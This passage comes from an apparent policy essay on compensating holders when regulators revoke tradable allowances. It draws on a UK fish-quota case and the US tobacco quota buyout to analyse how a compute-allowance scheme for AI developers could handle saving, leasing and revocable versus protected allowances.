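In *United Kingdom Association of Fish Producer Organisations v Secretary of State* (Cranston, 2013), the English High Court considered whether holders should be paid for quota they haven't used. The quota was held in units, each of which gave a share of Britain's annual catch of a species. In 2012 the government announced that it would take some units, without compensation, from organisations representing mainly larger boats and give them to boats under ten metres long.

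The government looked for quota that the organisations had consistently failed to use, lease or swap. For each species, it found the smallest amount left unused in any year from 2007 to 2010 and reallocated 80% of it. It included only species for which the small boats had nearly used up their own quota in at least one of those years. After appeals, the reallocation came to 7,901 units, about 0.1% of all units in the United Kingdom.

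Cranston decided that the units were "possessions" under the European Convention on Human Rights, because companies traded them, banks accepted them as security and the government taxed gains on their sale. But he found no unlawful interference. The operators of the larger boats had chosen not to use the quota and had found no one to take it, so he thought it had no market value. He dismissed a valuation of £1.4m as purely theoretical and concluded that the government owed nothing. Appleby and Pieraccini point out in *Fishing quota* that his reasoning may still have established quota as a possession.

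The decision could encourage holders to use quota they would otherwise leave unused. Before 1999, the government based each year's quotas on the catches of the previous three years. Some crews caught fish unnecessarily, or recorded catches they hadn't made, to protect their future share. The government introduced units in 1999 to end this, basing them on catches from 1994–1996. Officials had said that holders would never need to fish to keep their units, and in 2007 a minister told a parliamentary committee that quotas were "not ours to take back". Cranston nevertheless thought that a prudent fisherman could have foreseen a change.

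Choosing 2007–2010 prevented anyone from fishing more to escape this reallocation, as Cranston noted, but holders could still expect another. Suppose a compute regulator used the same method, and Birch had left 30, 15, 10 and 22 of its allowances unused in successive years. The smallest number is 10, so Birch would lose 8. If Birch expected another reallocation, it could avoid any loss by using all its allowances in one year out of every four, so the rule would reward occasional bursts of computing.

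The reasoning also fits compute less well than fish. The government wanted someone to catch the unused fish, whereas a regulator trying to slow AI would usually welcome unused allowances. The right to catch a year's fish also expires if nobody uses it, but a company can save compute allowances if the rules permit. If Birch was saving 40 allowances that other companies would have bought for $6m each, a court couldn't say that they had no value. Cranston's decision doesn't settle what the government would owe for taking quota like that.

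### The tobacco buyout and leased allowances

A legislature can pay compensation even when a court wouldn't require it. In October 2004 Congress abolished American tobacco quotas, which limited how much farmers could sell, and compensated both quota owners and tobacco growers, who were often different people. The Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress* counts about 57,000 active growers, most of whom owned some quota and rented more, and 359,000 owners who grew nothing. *Long-Lived Tobacco Program to End* (Capehart 2005) puts the total number of quota owners at 437,000, slightly above the roughly 416,000 in the Congressional Research Service report.

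Owners received $7 for each pound of quota and growers received $3 for each pound they could sell, in ten yearly instalments. Tobacco manufacturers and importers paid the total of about $9.6bn through a levy. An average grower in North Carolina produced about 45,000 pounds a year and owned a third of the quota for it. At these rates, the grower would receive about $240,000 and the landlords who owned the rest about $210,000.

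The choice of dates made the payments hard to manipulate. According to the Commodity Credit Corporation's *Tobacco Transition Payment Program* (2005), the money went to whoever owned the farm on 22 October 2004, the day the law took effect, but the amount depended on the farm's 2002 quota. The Farm Service Agency's *Tobacco Transition Payment Program* describes a payment to growers of ten cents a pound a year for each of their 2002, 2003 and 2004 crops.

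In Kentucky in 2001, tobacco quota sold for an average of $2.58 a pound and rented for 62 cents a pound per year. At 5% interest, that rent would have been worth $12.40 if buyers had expected it to last forever. The Congressional Research Service concludes that buyers were allowing for further quota cuts or abolition. The buyout gave owners $7 a pound, paid over ten years, which was worth about $5.40 up front, or about twice the sale price. If AI companies expected such a generous buyout, they would have a good reason to hold allowances back.

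AI laboratories might lease allowances too. An allowance for a unit of training compute can be used only once, so a company would sell it. But it could lease out allowances counted in chips or copies of a model, or a right to receive new allowances every year. Cloud companies might hold the allowances and rent them to laboratories along with chips.

Suppose Birch leases Alder the use of 100 units over two years, Alder decides when to use them, and the regulator revokes whatever is left at New Year. If the compensation goes to Birch, Alder gets nothing for the units it saved, so it will use 67 this year, the same number as without compensation. If Alder receives $5m for each remaining unit, it will use 50. Compensation for the rest of the lease should therefore go to the user, and compensation for later years to the owner.

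The two companies could make the same arrangement in their contract and adjust the rent to match. Existing contracts are a bigger problem. Anthropic, for example, has to pay for much of its cloud capacity even if the capacity goes unused. If a laboratory with such a contract lost allowances that its cloud provider held, the provider might collect both the compensation and the rent while the laboratory got nothing. Congress avoided a similar result with tobacco by paying growers separately.

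### Revocable and protected allowances

The German court in effect decided which nuclear quotas needed a remedy years after companies had received them. A compute regulator could make this distinction at the start by selling cheaper allowances that it could revoke without payment and more expensive ones that it would protect for a fixed term. If it revoked a protected allowance during that term, it would have to pay the holder the market price, so it could still stop a dangerous run.

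Shavell (2008) gives a general reason for protecting companies that have followed existing rules, which is that money already spent on meeting an old rule can reduce the benefits of changing it. If developers had installed meters and security equipment for one allowance scheme, replacing it after a year would waste much of that spending, which is a reason to keep the scheme stable for a time, though not permanently.

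Each company could choose the protection it needed. Birch might buy protected allowances for a 100-day training run and revocable ones for small experiments that it could stop with little loss. The regulator wouldn't have to judge which runs deserved a completion right, because developers with expensive runs would pay for protection.

The difference in price would also indicate how likely traders think revocation is. Suppose both kinds of allowance will be worth $6m next year if the regulator revokes nothing. If it revokes the revocable ones, they will be worthless and the protected ones will rise to $9m. With a 20% chance of revocation and no interest, a revocable allowance is worth $4.8m today and a protected one $6.6m. The revocable allowance is therefore 27% cheaper, which overstates the chance of revocation because scarcity makes protected allowances more valuable after a revocation.

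The design fails if companies can save both revocable and protected allowances. Suppose Birch has 50 of each and again sees a 50% chance of revocation at New Year. It uses the revocable ones this year and saves the protected ones. Birch doesn't rush, but the regulator then has nothing it can cancel without paying compensation.

A better rule would make only future years' allowances revocable and forbid companies to use them early. Suppose Birch has 60 protected allowances for this year and expects 60 revocable ones next year, with a 50% chance of losing all of them. If it can save this year's allowances, it saves 15 and uses 45. The risk of losing allowances without compensation caused a rush when it applied to saved allowances, but here it leads Birch to use fewer this year. Compensation for the future allowances wouldn't change this, because the payment wouldn't depend on how many Birch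 used this year.

The protected term should be short. Six months would cover a 100-day run and some testing. Over a longer term, better algorithms would make each allowance more powerful, and the regulator would have to pay to remove it. The law would need to promise this payment explicitly, since the peanut decision suggests that a date alone is not enough. For revocable allowances, the law could borrow the wording of the sulphur dioxide statute.

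Even clear wording might not convince companies that the government would refuse to pay. If a cut threatened to bankrupt a large developer, Congress might compensate it anyway, as it compensated tobacco owners. Companies that expected this would buy cheap revocable allowances and count on compensation. Small companies like Cedar would be less likely to receive it. They might also be unable to afford protected allowances, so uncompensated cuts would fall mostly on them.
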